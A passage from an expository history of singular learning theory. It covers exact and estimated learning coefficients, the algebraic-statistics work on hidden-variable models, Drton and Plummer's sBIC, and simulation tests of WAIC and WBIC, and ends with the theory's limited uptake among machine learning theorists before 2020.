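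Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, takes a similar approach to networks whose activation function is a power. Let d be the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's built-in symmetries, such as doubling one weight and halving another. If the derivative of the network's output has rank d at every real parameter that reproduces the truth, then λ = d/2 exactly. This can hold even where the set of functions the network computes crosses itself. If the rank falls to ρ at some such parameter, and that parameter lies inside the allowed region and gives a network with no redundant units, Graziani proves only that λ is at most (d + ρ)/4.

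### Item response theory and the remaining gaps

Recent work gives the exact learning coefficient for the two-parameter item response model, a standard model in educational testing. In this model, the probability that respondent i answers item j correctly depends on aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where θᵢ is the respondent's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong from weak respondents. When an item has zero discrimination, its difficulty has no effect on the probability, which creates a singularity. Takumi Ikejiri calculated the coefficient for the case without such items in a 2024 master's thesis, and Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani removed that restriction in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026).

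For M items and N respondents (at least two), λ = (M + N − 2 + D)/2, where D is the number of items whose true success probability varies between respondents, if D is at least 1. With 20 items and 100 respondents, the model has 139 free parameters. λ is 69 if the probability varies for all 20 items, 61.5 if it varies for only five, and 10 if every true probability is 1/2. The formula assumes that the same respondents take the same test repeatedly and independently. In practice, the number of respondents grows instead, and Suzuki and colleagues caution that their result does not directly apply to that case. They leave the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, as an open problem.

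Exact values remain rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes explicit resolution as generally impractical and concentrates on models with two parameters. For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, researchers are still publishing bounds, as in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), which counts the input and output as layers. No formula comparable to Aoyagi's gives the exact coefficient of a deep network with tanh or ReLU units, or of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Nearly all the exact results also assume that the model contains the true distribution. Where no exact result applies, researchers estimate λ by sampling from the posterior.

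## The work of algebraic statisticians

Many of the researchers outside Watanabe's group who worked on learning coefficients came from algebraic statistics. This field studies statistical models as sets of probability distributions that satisfy polynomial equations. For example, two yes-or-no variables have four joint probabilities, p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁, and are independent exactly when p₀₀p₁₁ = p₀₁p₁₀. The independence model is therefore a curved surface inside the three-dimensional set of all joint distributions of the two variables. In 1998 Persi Diaconis and Bernd Sturmfels used polynomial algebra to sample tables of counts with fixed totals. A 2001 book by Giovanni Pistone, Eva Riccomagno and Henry Wynn gave the field its name.

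### Hidden variables and the dimension of a model

Singularities entered this field through discrete models with hidden variables. The simplest is the naive Bayes model, in which a hidden class influences several observed features that are independent within each class. With two classes and two yes-or-no features, the model has five parameters: the probability t of the first class and two feature probabilities for each class. But the joint distribution of the two features has only three free probabilities, so no amount of data can determine all five parameters.

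Dan Geiger, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek addressed this problem in a 1996 conference paper, *Asymptotic Model Selection for Directed Networks with Hidden Variables*. They replaced the parameter count in BIC with the dimension of the model, meaning the number of free parameters needed to describe its distributions near the best fit. This equals the rank of the Jacobian matrix, which contains the derivatives of the observable probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. In the example above, the count falls from five to three. Their heuristic argument used Laplace's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic bowl.

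In 2001 the same three researchers and Henry King described the geometry of such models. Without hidden variables, the distributions of a discrete or Gaussian network form a smooth surface, a case to which Dominique Haughton had extended Schwarz's proof in 1988. With hidden variables, the distributions form a set of smooth pieces of different dimensions, which the researchers called a stratified exponential family. They also located the singular points of naive Bayes models with two classes and yes-or-no features. Their work did not depend on Watanabe's. It showed that the classical justification of BIC does not cover networks with hidden variables, but it did not give the correct formula for the free energy at the singular points.

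### The free energy of naive Bayes models

Dmitry Rusakov and Geiger gave that formula for these models in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks*, a 2002 conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 2005. When there are three or more features and the prior density is bounded between two positive constants, the coefficient of log n depends on how many features the hidden class affects in the true distribution, and the multiplicity is always 1.

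| True distribution | λ with k features | λ with 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| The class affects at least three features | (2k + 1)/2 | 10.5 |
| The class affects exactly two features | (2k − 1)/2 | 9.5 |
| All features are independent | (k + 1)/2 | 5.5 |

The first row is BIC's value. The last row comes from comparing two ways the model can produce independent features. Both require the k overall feature frequencies to be right, which contributes k/2 to λ. In the first, the two classes have the same feature probabilities. Near such parameters the remaining loss behaves like the sum of uᵢ²uⱼ² over all pairs of features, where uᵢ is the difference between the classes on feature i. Rusakov and Geiger used blow-ups to show that this sum contributes k/4. In the second, one class has probability zero, which is only one further condition and contributes 1/2. For three or more features, 1/2 is smaller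 than k/4, so λ = (k + 1)/2. With two features the contributions are equal, so λ = 3/2 and m = 3. The dimension of 1996 gives the right λ in that case but omits the term 2 log log n.

The difference matters when a researcher asks whether a hidden class exists. With ten features, the model without the class has λ = 5. If that model is true, adding the class increases the λ log n penalty by ½ log n, or about 3.5 at 1,000 observations, whereas it increases the BIC penalty by 5.5 log n, or about 38.

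Rusakov and Geiger also argued against removing the singular points, which have zero volume, from the larger model and applying BIC to the smooth remainder. If the simpler model is true, the observed frequencies fall very close to the singular points, where the regular formula has very large errors. A researcher who gives the simpler model a prior probability p should expect this in a fraction p of large data sets.

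They derived their formulas with the method from Watanabe's 2001 article, so the formulas' agreement with his theorem does not test it independently. They also assumed that the observed frequencies stop changing once the sample is large enough, which removes the sampling noise that Watanabe's theorem covers. In a follow-up, *Automated Analytic Asymptotic Evaluation of the Marginal Likelihood for Latent Models*, they combined existing resolution algorithms with their own methods to automate such calculations.

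### From functions to ideals

In 2009 the textbook *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics*, by Mathias Drton, Sturmfels and Seth Sullivant, introduced the asymptotics of the free energy to readers who already knew the algebra. Shaowei Lin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, then looked for calculations that computer algebra could carry out. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) started from a difficulty in Watanabe's method. The excess loss K contains logarithms, and general algorithms for resolving its singularities require a lot of computation on such functions, even though the model's probabilities are often polynomials.

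Suppose the data can take k values, the true probabilities q₁, …, q_k are all positive, and the model gives the probabilities pᵢ(w). Near the best parameters, K then lies between two positive multiples of the sum of (pᵢ(w) − qᵢ)². Lin proved that λ and m depend only on the ideal that the differences pᵢ(w) − qᵢ generate, which he later called the fiber ideal. A researcher can therefore replace the differences with simpler generators of the same ideal, as in the earlier calculation for the normal mixture.

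In *What is Singular Learning Theory?*, Lin (2012) uses an example from a study of 132 schizophrenic patients, in which researchers wanted to know whether recovery time was connected to how often relatives visited. The data form a table with three ranges of recovery time and three frequencies of visits. A model with two hidden classes of patients has nine parameters: the class probability t and two free probabilities for each variable in each class.

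A change of generators gives λ for this model when time and visits are in fact independent. Let rᵢ and sⱼ be the model's row and column totals, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the differences between the two classes in their row and column probabilities. Then

pᵢⱼ − rᵢsⱼ = t(1 − t)·uᵢ·vⱼ.

The ideal therefore has three kinds of generator: the errors in the row totals, the errors in the column totals, and the products t(1 − t)uᵢvⱼ. The four free errors in the totals contribute 4/2 = 2 to λ. The sum of the squared products behaves like t²(1 − t)² times |u|² times |v|², and these factors depend on separate variables. Their coefficients are 1/2, 1 and 1, and the product takes the smallest, so λ = 2 + 1/2 = 5/2. This value is smaller than both half the number of parameters (9/2) and half the dimension of the model (7/2).

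For models that do not simplify so easily, Lin extended the Newton diagram method from single functions to ideals. The extended method always gives an upper bound on λ, and it gives the exact value under a checkable condition. He implemented these tools in a library for the algebra program Singular. At the time, no program could compute the coefficients directly, and programs for resolving singularities could not handle problems of the size that arises in statistics.

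Lin also studied the boundary of the parameter space, which matters because a simpler model often lies on the boundary of a larger one. The shape of the boundary can change λ. For example, if K = x² on a square around the origin, then λ = 1/2. On the cusp-shaped region where x is positive and y lies between −x² and x², the area where K is below ε is proportional to ε^(3/2), so λ = 3/2. Finding the point with the smallest local coefficient, which determines λ, is a hard problem.

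Lin's 2011 Berkeley thesis developed these methods at length. In a talk that September, Lin (2011) described the central task as finding a change of variables that turns the fiber ideal into products of powers, for both discrete and Gaussian models. The same year, Piotr Zwiernik studied tree-shaped networks of binary variables in which all the inner nodes are hidden. A naive Bayes model is such a tree with a single hidden node, so his formulas extend those of Rusakov and Geiger.

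### The workshop of December 2011

The two groups met at a workshop in Palo Alto, California, from 12 to 16 December 2011. The American Institute of Mathematics held it with support from the US National Science Foundation, and Russell Steele, Sturmfels and Watanabe organised it. According to the workshop's page, its goals were to introduce statisticians and computer scientists to the theory, to list open problems in algebraic geometry that statistical models raise, and to write core materials that both geometers and statisticians could read. The organisers acknowledged that statisticians had rarely cited the existing work.

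Their list of statistical problems included the relation of WAIC to older criteria, its behaviour in finite samples, and data with missing values or measurement error. The *AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides* include talks by Drton on reduced-rank regression, Lin on the geometer's view of the theory, and Anton Leykin on computing learning coefficients with symbolic and numerical methods. The institute lists two papers as results of the workshop, one of which is Watanabe's paper on WBIC, his estimate of free energy from posterior samples.

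Drton and Martyn Plummer also credit a workshop at the institute, almost certainly this one, with starting their collaboration on sBIC. They circulated *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* in 2013 and published it in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2017.

### How sBIC avoids the circular argument

As with the rank in reduced-rank regression, a statistician must already know which smaller model, if any, contains the true distribution to calculate the right penalty. Estimating the true distribution first and looking up its λ does not help. A fitted mixture of two normal distributions will almost never coincide exactly with a single normal distribution, so the lookup returns the regular value even when one component is enough. Drton and Plummer therefore average over the possibilities. Their method has four steps:

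1. For each model and each of its submodels, take the learning coefficient and multiplicity that hold when the true distribution is a typical member of that submodel.
2. For each such pair, approximate the probability of the data by the model's maximum likelihood times n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1).
3. For each model, average these approximations over its submodels and the model itself, with weights proportional to their posterior probabilities.
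4. The weights depend on the unknown probabilities of the data under each model, so replace these too with their approximations, and solve the resulting equations.

Drton and Plummer present the fourth step as a heuristic and do not derive it. They prove that the equations have exactly one solution in which every unknown is positive. To find it, one starts with the smallest model, for which the method gives ordinary BIC, and works upward, solving one quadratic equation per model.

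With two nested models there is a single quadratic equation. Let model 1 be a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and let model 2 be a mixture of two such distributions with an unknown weight. Model 1 is regular with one parameter, so its approximation L₁ is its maximum likelihood times n^(−1/2). Model 2 has λ = 3/4 if one component is enough and λ = 3/2 if it is not, with m = 1 in both cases. Its two candidate approximations are therefore

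A = (maximum likelihood of model 2) · n^(−3/4) and B = (maximum likelihood of model 2) · n^(−3/2).

If the two models are equally probable before the data arrive, the averaged approximation L₂ satisfies

L₂ = (A·L₁ + B·L₂) / (L₁ + L₂).

Multiplying out gives L₂² + (L₁ − B)·L₂ − A·L₁ = 0. Its positive solution is

L₂ = ½ · [B − L₁ + √((L₁ − B)² + 4·A·L₁)].

The sBIC score of model 2 is log L₂, and its penalty is the maximum log-likelihood minus this score. The table gives the results for 1,000 observations.

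| Gain in log-likelihood from the second component | Penalty, sBIC | Penalty, BIC | Probability of model 2, sBIC | Probability of model 2, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 19% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 83% | 13% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 98.7% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 10.4 | 10.4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the second component barely improves the fit, sBIC's penalty for the two-component model is close to ¾ log n, or 5.2. The penalty rises to BIC's 1.5 log n as the evidence for two components grows. If the second component raises the log-likelihood by 5, sBIC chooses two components and BIC chooses one. The likelihood ratio statistic is then 10, well above the 5% critical value of 4.9 that the corrected theory gives for a similar test at this sample size, so sBIC's choice looks better.

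Drton and Plummer proved two properties of sBIC for large samples. The probability that it selects the smallest true model tends to 1, and for any true model its score differs from the log probability of the data only by bounded terms. BIC has the first property in many singular problems but lacks the second. The proofs assume that the maximum likelihoods of any two true models have a bounded ratio. Normal mixtures with unbounded means violate this assumption because of the log log n growth that Hartigan discovered, so the example above needs bounded means.

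### Simulations and data

The paper opens with a numerical check of the theory behind the criterion. Drton and Plummer computed the probability of the data under the two-component mixture by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. They did this for 200 samples at each of six sample sizes n from 50 to 100. If the theory is right, twice the logarithm of this probability, measured relative to the true distribution, should fall linearly in log n with slope −2λ.

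The slope was −2.98 for data from a real two-component mixture, where the predicted value was −3. For standard normal data it was −1.62, while the singular theory predicts −1.5 and the parameter count gives −3. This check uses no algebraic geometry, so it is better independent evidence than agreement between researchers who share Watanabe's method, but it covers only one small model and a narrow range of sample sizes.

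Drton and Plummer ran 200 simulations at each sample size for a reduced-rank regression with 10 outputs, 15 inputs and a true rank of 5. With 300 observations, sBIC selected the right rank in the large majority of cases, while BIC selected 3 or 4 in almost all of them. With 1,000 observations, each criterion was wrong only twice. WBIC selected a wider spread of ranks, but Drton and Plummer had used the default priors in Watanabe's code and expected that tuning them would help.

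For most mixture models nobody knows the exact learning coefficients, so Drton and Plummer used upper bounds. The consistency proof still holds with bounds, as long as they increase with the size of the model and of the true submodel. For data from a mixture of four binomial distributions, sBIC found the fourth component at smaller sample sizes than BIC did, and the tighter of two bounds worked better.

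They also compared sBIC with full Bayesian calculations on two well-known data sets:

- The first contains 143 observations of changes in six currencies' exchange rates against the pound. An earlier Bayesian analysis had given the model with two hidden factors a probability of 0.88 or 0.98, depending on the prior, and the model with three factors almost all the rest. BIC was more confident in two factors than this analysis, and sBIC came closer to it.
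- The second contains the velocities of galaxies, to which statisticians often fit normal mixtures. BIC favoured three to five components and fell quickly beyond that. The sBIC score was highest for six, with five close behind, and the resulting probabilities were nearer to those of a published Bayesian analysis.

Both comparisons show that sBIC imitates a Bayesian analysis with particular priors. They cannot show which number of factors or components is right.

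The last experiments showed a weakness of sBIC. In latent class analysis, which is naive Bayes with any number of classes, λ depends on the prior for the class probabilities. Drton and Plummer used a Dirichlet prior, whose parameter φ controls how much weight the prior gives to class probabilities near zero. For r yes-or-no items, each superfluous class adds φ/2 to the bound on λ, whereas BIC adds (r + 1)/2. With eight items and a uniform prior (φ = 1), the penalty for an extra class is ½ log n, compared with 4.5 log n under BIC. Under that prior, sBIC chose six classes, the largest number considered, in all but a few cases.

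Larger values of φ corrected this. In 100 simulated samples, each with 100 observations from four equally large classes, BIC found four classes in 53 samples, sBIC with φ = 3 in 62, and sBIC with φ = 4 in 96. Drton and Plummer recommended φ = r/2 or slightly more. Above r/2, the numbers are no longer learning coefficients for any prior that is positive at all values of the item probabilities, so choosing φ slightly above r/2 gives up some of the Bayesian justification in return for better selection.

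### The printed discussion and the remaining limits

Drton and Plummer presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in London on 5 October 2016, and the journal printed it with a discussion. The contributors included Gerda Claeskens, Judith Rousseau, Christian Robert, Geoffrey McLachlan and Toru Imai, who later studied how to estimate λ from data.

Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) compared sBIC with WBIC in their contribution. WBIC needs no learning coefficients or bounds on them, so statisticians can apply it more widely when posterior sampling is feasible. It also requires an explicit prior, whereas sBIC uses the prior only through λ. They regarded sensitivity to the prior as a basic feature of Bayesian model choice, and pointed out that one of them, Anthony Pettitt, had demonstrated it for the galaxy data with Ewan Cameron in 2014. On this view, the default priors put WBIC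 at a disadvantage in the rank experiment, so its results there are weak evidence against the method itself.

Friel and colleagues also complained that the paper did not explain why WBIC had done worse. They simulated 100 samples of 50 observations and 100 samples of 1,000 from normal mixtures, and compared WBIC with an accurate Monte Carlo estimate of the log probability of the data. WBIC tended to be too high, most clearly at 50 observations. They asked whether sBIC has the same fault for normal mixtures, since the galaxy results could not settle the question.

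The paper also discusses other limits of the construction. A model's score depends on which submodels the researcher includes, although removing those that fit badly changes it very little. The researcher must fit all the submodels first, which rules out the usual step-by-step searches when there are very many candidates. Drton, Lin, Luca Weihs and Zwiernik nevertheless obtained promising results for Gaussian models with hidden tree structures, and Weihs wrote an R package that computes the criterion. The criterion still needs a coefficient or a useful bound for every pair of model and submodel, and no table of these exists for deep nonlinear networks.

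Averaging is also a substitute for mathematics that nobody has worked out. Each learning coefficient describes the behavior as n grows with the true distribution fixed, so λ jumps when the true distribution moves onto a singularity, but for any finite sample the free energy changes smoothly. Drton and Plummer wrote that a criterion without reference to other models would need a uniform expansion, a single formula accurate both at and near a singularity, and that they knew of none for any statistical model. Rusakov and Geiger had pointed to the same need in 2002, when they considered samples from the simpler model that fall close to its singular points.

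## Simulations and the use of Watanabe's criteria in applied statistics

Watanabe's theorems describe large samples but do not give the sample size at which their formulas become accurate. Simulations can test the formulas at a given sample size, because the researcher chooses the true distribution and can calculate the generalization error. Every such test requires averages over a singular posterior, which are difficult to compute.

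### Sampling from a singular posterior

The standard tool is the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through parameter space. The computer proposes a small random step from the current parameter. It accepts the step if the posterior density rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. After enough steps, the parameters along the path are a sample from the posterior.

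In a regular model the posterior is a single bell-shaped peak, and a random walk with steps about as wide as the peak explores it quickly. For the network a·tanh(bx), with zero as the true function, the posterior has four arms along the axes. With 1,000 observations, an arm is only a few hundredths wide at distance 1 from the centre, so the walk must take similarly small steps and needs roughly a thousand of them to travel that distance. If the parameters that fit well lie in separate regions, the walk may never cross from one to another. *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the same difficulty for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to take longer steps.

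Physicists had met this problem in spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials with very many local energy minima. Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, simulated several copies of the system at different temperatures and let the copies trade states. In the Bayesian version, the copies run at inverse temperatures between 0, which gives the prior, and 1, which gives the posterior. Copies near the prior move freely between regions. Two copies at β₁ and β₂, with current parameters w₁ and w₂, trade places with probability

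min{1, exp[(β₂ − β₁) · n · (Lₙ(w₂) − Lₙ(w₁))]}.

This rule leaves the distribution at each temperature unchanged, so the copy at β = 1 still samples the posterior, but it now receives parameters from regions it could not have reached alone.

Nagata and Watanabe proposed exchange Monte Carlo for singular models in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method for Bayesian Learning of Singular Learning Machines* (2006) and developed it in a 2008 journal article, *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines*. In experiments with a normal mixture, it gave better predictions on new data than conventional Monte Carlo. This suggests that the conventional runs had not reached the whole posterior. If so, tests that rely on such runs can understate the advantage of Bayesian prediction.

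Singular learning theory also helps to choose the temperatures. In large samples and without noise, β times the total excess loss follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, so the rate at which neighbouring copies trade places depends only on λ and the ratio β₂/β₁. If each β is twice the one before, the rate is 67% for λ = 1 and 13% for λ = 10. A singular model therefore needs fewer copies than a regular model with the same number of parameters. *Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* followed an earlier mathematical analysis of the rate with a numerical one.

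### The test of WAIC in 2010

Watanabe's 2010 article linking WAIC to cross-validation includes a simulation. The model was a network with three inputs, three tanh hidden units, three outputs and 18 weights. The true function needed only one hidden unit. Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 200 observations each and sampled each posterior with ten separate Metropolis runs to reduce the effect of local minima.

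Watanabe compared WAIC with leave-one-out cross-validation and two forms of the deviance information criterion (DIC), which many Bayesian statisticians used at the time. The original DIC estimates complexity by comparing the average log-likelihood over the posterior with the log-likelihood at the average parameter. A later form uses the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. WAIC instead computes the posterior variance of the log-likelihood for each observation and adds these variances up. The table gives each quantity relative to the loss of the true distribution.

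| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |
| DIC, variance form | 0.0415 | 0.0235 |
| DIC, original form | −35.1 | 19.1 |

With 100 data sets, the errors of WAIC and cross-validation are within chance variation, but the error of the variance form of DIC is about five standard errors. The original DIC fails because the average of several good parameters can be a bad one. For example, the parameters (2, 3) and (−2, −3) give the same function, 2·tanh(3x), but their average, (0, 0), gives the zero function.

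WAIC and cross-validation had a correlation of 0.996 across the data sets. The correlation between WAIC and the true error was −0.87, close to the −1 that the theory predicts for large samples. Watanabe estimated λ at 5.6 and ν at 7.9, whereas a regular model would have 9 for both. These estimates agree with the averages in the table partly because they come from the same simulation. As a separate check, the estimate of λ is below the upper bound of 6 for this network, which is the sum of 3 for the necessary unit and 3/2 for each of the two superfluous ones.

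### WBIC and its temperature

WAIC estimates prediction error, and WBIC estimates the free energy. Watanabe introduced WBIC in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2013. Let F(β) be the free energy with every likelihood raised to the power β. Then F(0) = 0 and F(1) = Fₙ, and the slope of F at β is the average total loss n·Lₙ(w) over the posterior at inverse temperature β. By the mean value theorem, this average loss equals the free energy at some β* between 0 and 1. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) interprets β* as the inverse temperature at which the distribution is equally far from the prior and the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

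The value of β* is unknown, but the theory supplies an approximation. By the gamma law above, the average excess loss at inverse temperature β is about λ/β, so

average of n·Lₙ(w) ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ/β.

The free energy is about n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n, and the average total loss at inverse temperature β is about n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ/β. The two expressions are equal when β = 1/log n, whatever the value of λ. WBIC is the average total loss at this value of β, which is about 0.145 for 1,000 observations. A statistician can therefore estimate the free energy from samples at a single temperature, without knowing λ, while direct calculation needs samples at many values of β between 0 and 1.

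The approximation leaves two errors that grow with n. The first is a random term with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most √(½λ log n), which is 1.6 for λ = 3/4 and 1,000 observations. This term vanishes if the noise has opposite signs on the two sides of the best parameters and cancels, as it does for regular models and reduced-rank regression. The second is the term (m − 1) log log n, which WBIC omits.

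Watanabe tested WBIC on 100 simulated data sets of 500 observations each, drawn from a reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. WBIC was lowest at rank 3 for every data set. He also used the formula above to estimate λ, dividing the difference between the average losses at inverse temperatures 1/log n and 1.5/log n by the difference in 1/β.

| Rank allowed | Average WBIC, relative to rank 3 | Exact λ | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
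|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,829 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3,018 | 10 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The absolute level of WBIC is also close to the theoretical prediction. At rank 3, WBIC exceeded the loss of the true distribution by 71.1 on average. The theory predicts about 70.4, which is the leading term λ log n (83.9) minus the roughly 13.5 by which fitting the noise should lower the total loss.

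This success does not extend to every prior. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1, the prior for the mean is normal with standard deviation 10, and 50 observations have an average of zero. The exact free energy exceeds the loss at the best parameter by ½ log(1 + 100n), or 4.26, but WBIC estimates this excess as 1.95. The difference is log 10 and does not shrink as n grows. The theorem allows this because it does not determine the bounded terms, but the error grows with each such parameter and favours larger models. It may account for part of the bias that Friel and colleagues found in normal mixtures, where WBIC overestimated the probability of the data. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) studies this bias.

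### Better estimates of the learning coefficient

Watanabe's estimate of λ depends on the choice of two temperatures. In his 2019 paper, Imai removed one of them by letting the gap between them shrink to zero. The average loss is then differentiated with respect to β, and its slope is minus the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. Since the slope of λ/β is −λ/β²,

λ ≈ β² × (posterior variance of the total log-likelihood), at β = 1/log n.

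Imai tested his estimator of λ on the two-component normal mixture with one true component, for which λ = 3/4. Over 1,000 simulations at each sample size, it averaged 0.835 at 50 observations and 0.764 at 1,000. Watanabe's estimator uses two temperatures, and to save computation he had sampled at only one and reweighted those samples to approximate the other. With the second inverse temperature at twice the first, reweighting gave 1.15 and 1.03 at the same sample sizes. Separate runs at the two temperatures gave 0.86 and 0.78, so the reweighting caused most of the bias.

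The standard deviation of Imai's estimator was about 0.14 at both sample sizes. In theory it shrinks only like 1/√(log n), so halving it would require raising the sample size to its fourth power. If the true distribution is known, one can reduce this variation by averaging over many simulated data sets. Imai did this to estimate coefficients that sBIC needs and nobody had calculated. His values for reduced-rank regression were close to the exact ones, but averaging cannot remove bias. For a mixture of three binomial distributions with one true component, he obtained 1.29 from samples of 10,000 observations, although the true value is known to be at most 1.

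In 2024, Liu and Suzuki's *Learning under Singularity* proposed a criterion that adds a penalty of λ log n to WAIC's measure of fit, the training loss of the Bayesian predictor. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, used this relation to estimate λ by subtracting n times the training loss from WBIC and dividing by log n. The table shows their results for a mixture of two Poisson distributions with one true component, at 750 observations. The exact λ is again 0.75.

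| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.23 |
| Watanabe, β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Imai | 0.754 | 0.13 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The new estimator also copes better with faulty sampling, because it uses an average, whereas Imai's uses a variance, which magnifies outliers. In one run with a mixture of four normal distributions, where λ = 1.25, a stray stretch of the Markov chain produced an estimate of 4.07 with Imai's formula and 1.59 with the new one. Takio and Suzuki had no full theoretical explanation for the new estimator's smaller variance.

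These tests confirm the predicted constants, not only the rates, at a few hundred observations. They also exposed errors that the theorems allow, such as WBIC's insensitivity to the prior. But the largest model in Watanabe's tests had 72 weights, and his samplers could explore its posterior. No test covered a model that has degenerate best parameters and does not contain the true distribution, which is the case where the finite-variance condition can fail. The models with ranks 1 and 2 in the reduced-rank test did not contain the true distribution, but they behave like regular models once their redundant weights are removed. The simulations therefore give little assurance about large networks trained on real data, for which researchers later used the same temperature to estimate the local learning coefficient.

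### WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation in practice

WAIC reached applied statisticians mainly through researchers outside Watanabe's group. In a 2014 article, Andrew Gelman, Jessica Hwang and Aki Vehtari reviewed it alongside Akaike's criterion and DIC, calling it the "Watanabe–Akaike information criterion". Richard McElreath taught it in his textbook *Statistical Rethinking*. In 2017 Vehtari, Gelman and Jonah Gabry described fast ways to calculate WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, and implemented them in the R package loo. They recommended cross-validation because it was more reliable in finite samples with weak priors or influential observations.

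Vehtari and colleagues approximate leave-one-out cross-validation without refitting the model n times. Weighting each sampled parameter by 1/p(Xᵢ|w) removes observation i from the posterior, but a few very large weights can dominate the result. They therefore fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replace them with smoother values. If the fitted shape parameter exceeds about 0.7, the estimate for that observation is unreliable, and they recommend refitting the model without it.

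A linear regression with noise variance 1 and a flat prior shows where the two criteria differ. The leverage of an observation is how much its fitted value changes when its output increases by one unit. In this model the theoretical shape parameter equals the leverage, and the raw weights have infinite variance when the leverage is at least 1/2. The table gives the average loss for one observation, without the constant ½ log 2π.

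| | Leverage 0.05 | Leverage 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a new output at the same input | 0.524 | 0.794 |
| WAIC | 0.526 | 0.829 |
| Exact leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.526 | 1.305 |

WAIC and cross-validation agree when leverage is low. When leverage is high, cross-validation measures how well the model predicts an unusual observation left out of the fit. That is the relevant quantity if future inputs will come from the same population, and WAIC is then too optimistic. If the inputs are fixed, as in a designed experiment, the relevant quantity is how well the model predicts new outcomes at those same inputs, and WAIC is much closer to it than cross-validation is.

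In his 2022 review, Watanabe cites fixed or dependent inputs as the case that favours WAIC. He also acknowledges that the weighted form of cross-validation becomes unstable when a sample contains a high-leverage observation, and cites an improved calculation. The two sides thus disagree more about which prediction problem is typical than about the mathematics. For independent data without high-leverage observations, choosing between WAIC and cross-validation makes little difference.

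Users of WAIC have little reason to learn the theory behind it, because they can calculate it from just the log-likelihood of each observation at each sampled parameter, without λ or ν. Most of the reasons Vehtari and colleagues gave for choosing between the criteria apply equally to regular models. A citation of WAIC is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has adopted singular learning theory. The statisticians who worked on WBIC had to engage with the theory more closely, because it justifies the criterion's fixed temperature of 1/log n and describes its error. Suzuki has since written a book of 100 exercises on WAIC and WBIC for users of R and Stan, which many applied Bayesians use to fit their models.

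## Why machine learning theorists paid little attention before 2020

WAIC spread through applied statistics because its users did not need the theory behind it. Watanabe had written his first papers for machine learning theorists, but few of them outside his own circle used the theory until about 2020. The evidence for this is indirect and consists of the venues where the papers appeared and the remarks of researchers who worked on related problems.

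### Where the papers appeared

Theorists had an early chance to see the work. NeurIPS, the field's main conference, accepted a paper on singularities every year from 1999 to 2002. Watanabe wrote the first two. The third, *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2001), came from Shun-ichi Amari's group at RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, and argued that criteria such as Akaike's do not apply at singularities. The fourth, by Watanabe and Amari, was on true distributions close to a singularity.

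After 2002 the theory appeared mostly in publications that fewer machine learning theorists read. NII's publication list includes at least five articles by Watanabe and his co-authors in *Neural Networks* between 2005 and 2010, two in *Neurocomputing* and five in the transactions of Japan's electronics and communication engineers. The group also published in journals that more machine learning theorists read, but usually on a different subject. Its papers in the NeurIPS proceedings and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2006, *Neural Computation* in 2007 and *Machine Learning* in 2009 all concerned variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a distribution that is easier to compute. In 2007 the group presented five papers at a European neural network conference in Porto and one at ICML, the other large machine learning conference. Watanabe's invited talks abroad, in Berkeley,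 France, Palo Alto and South Korea, were mainly for algebraic statisticians and geometers.

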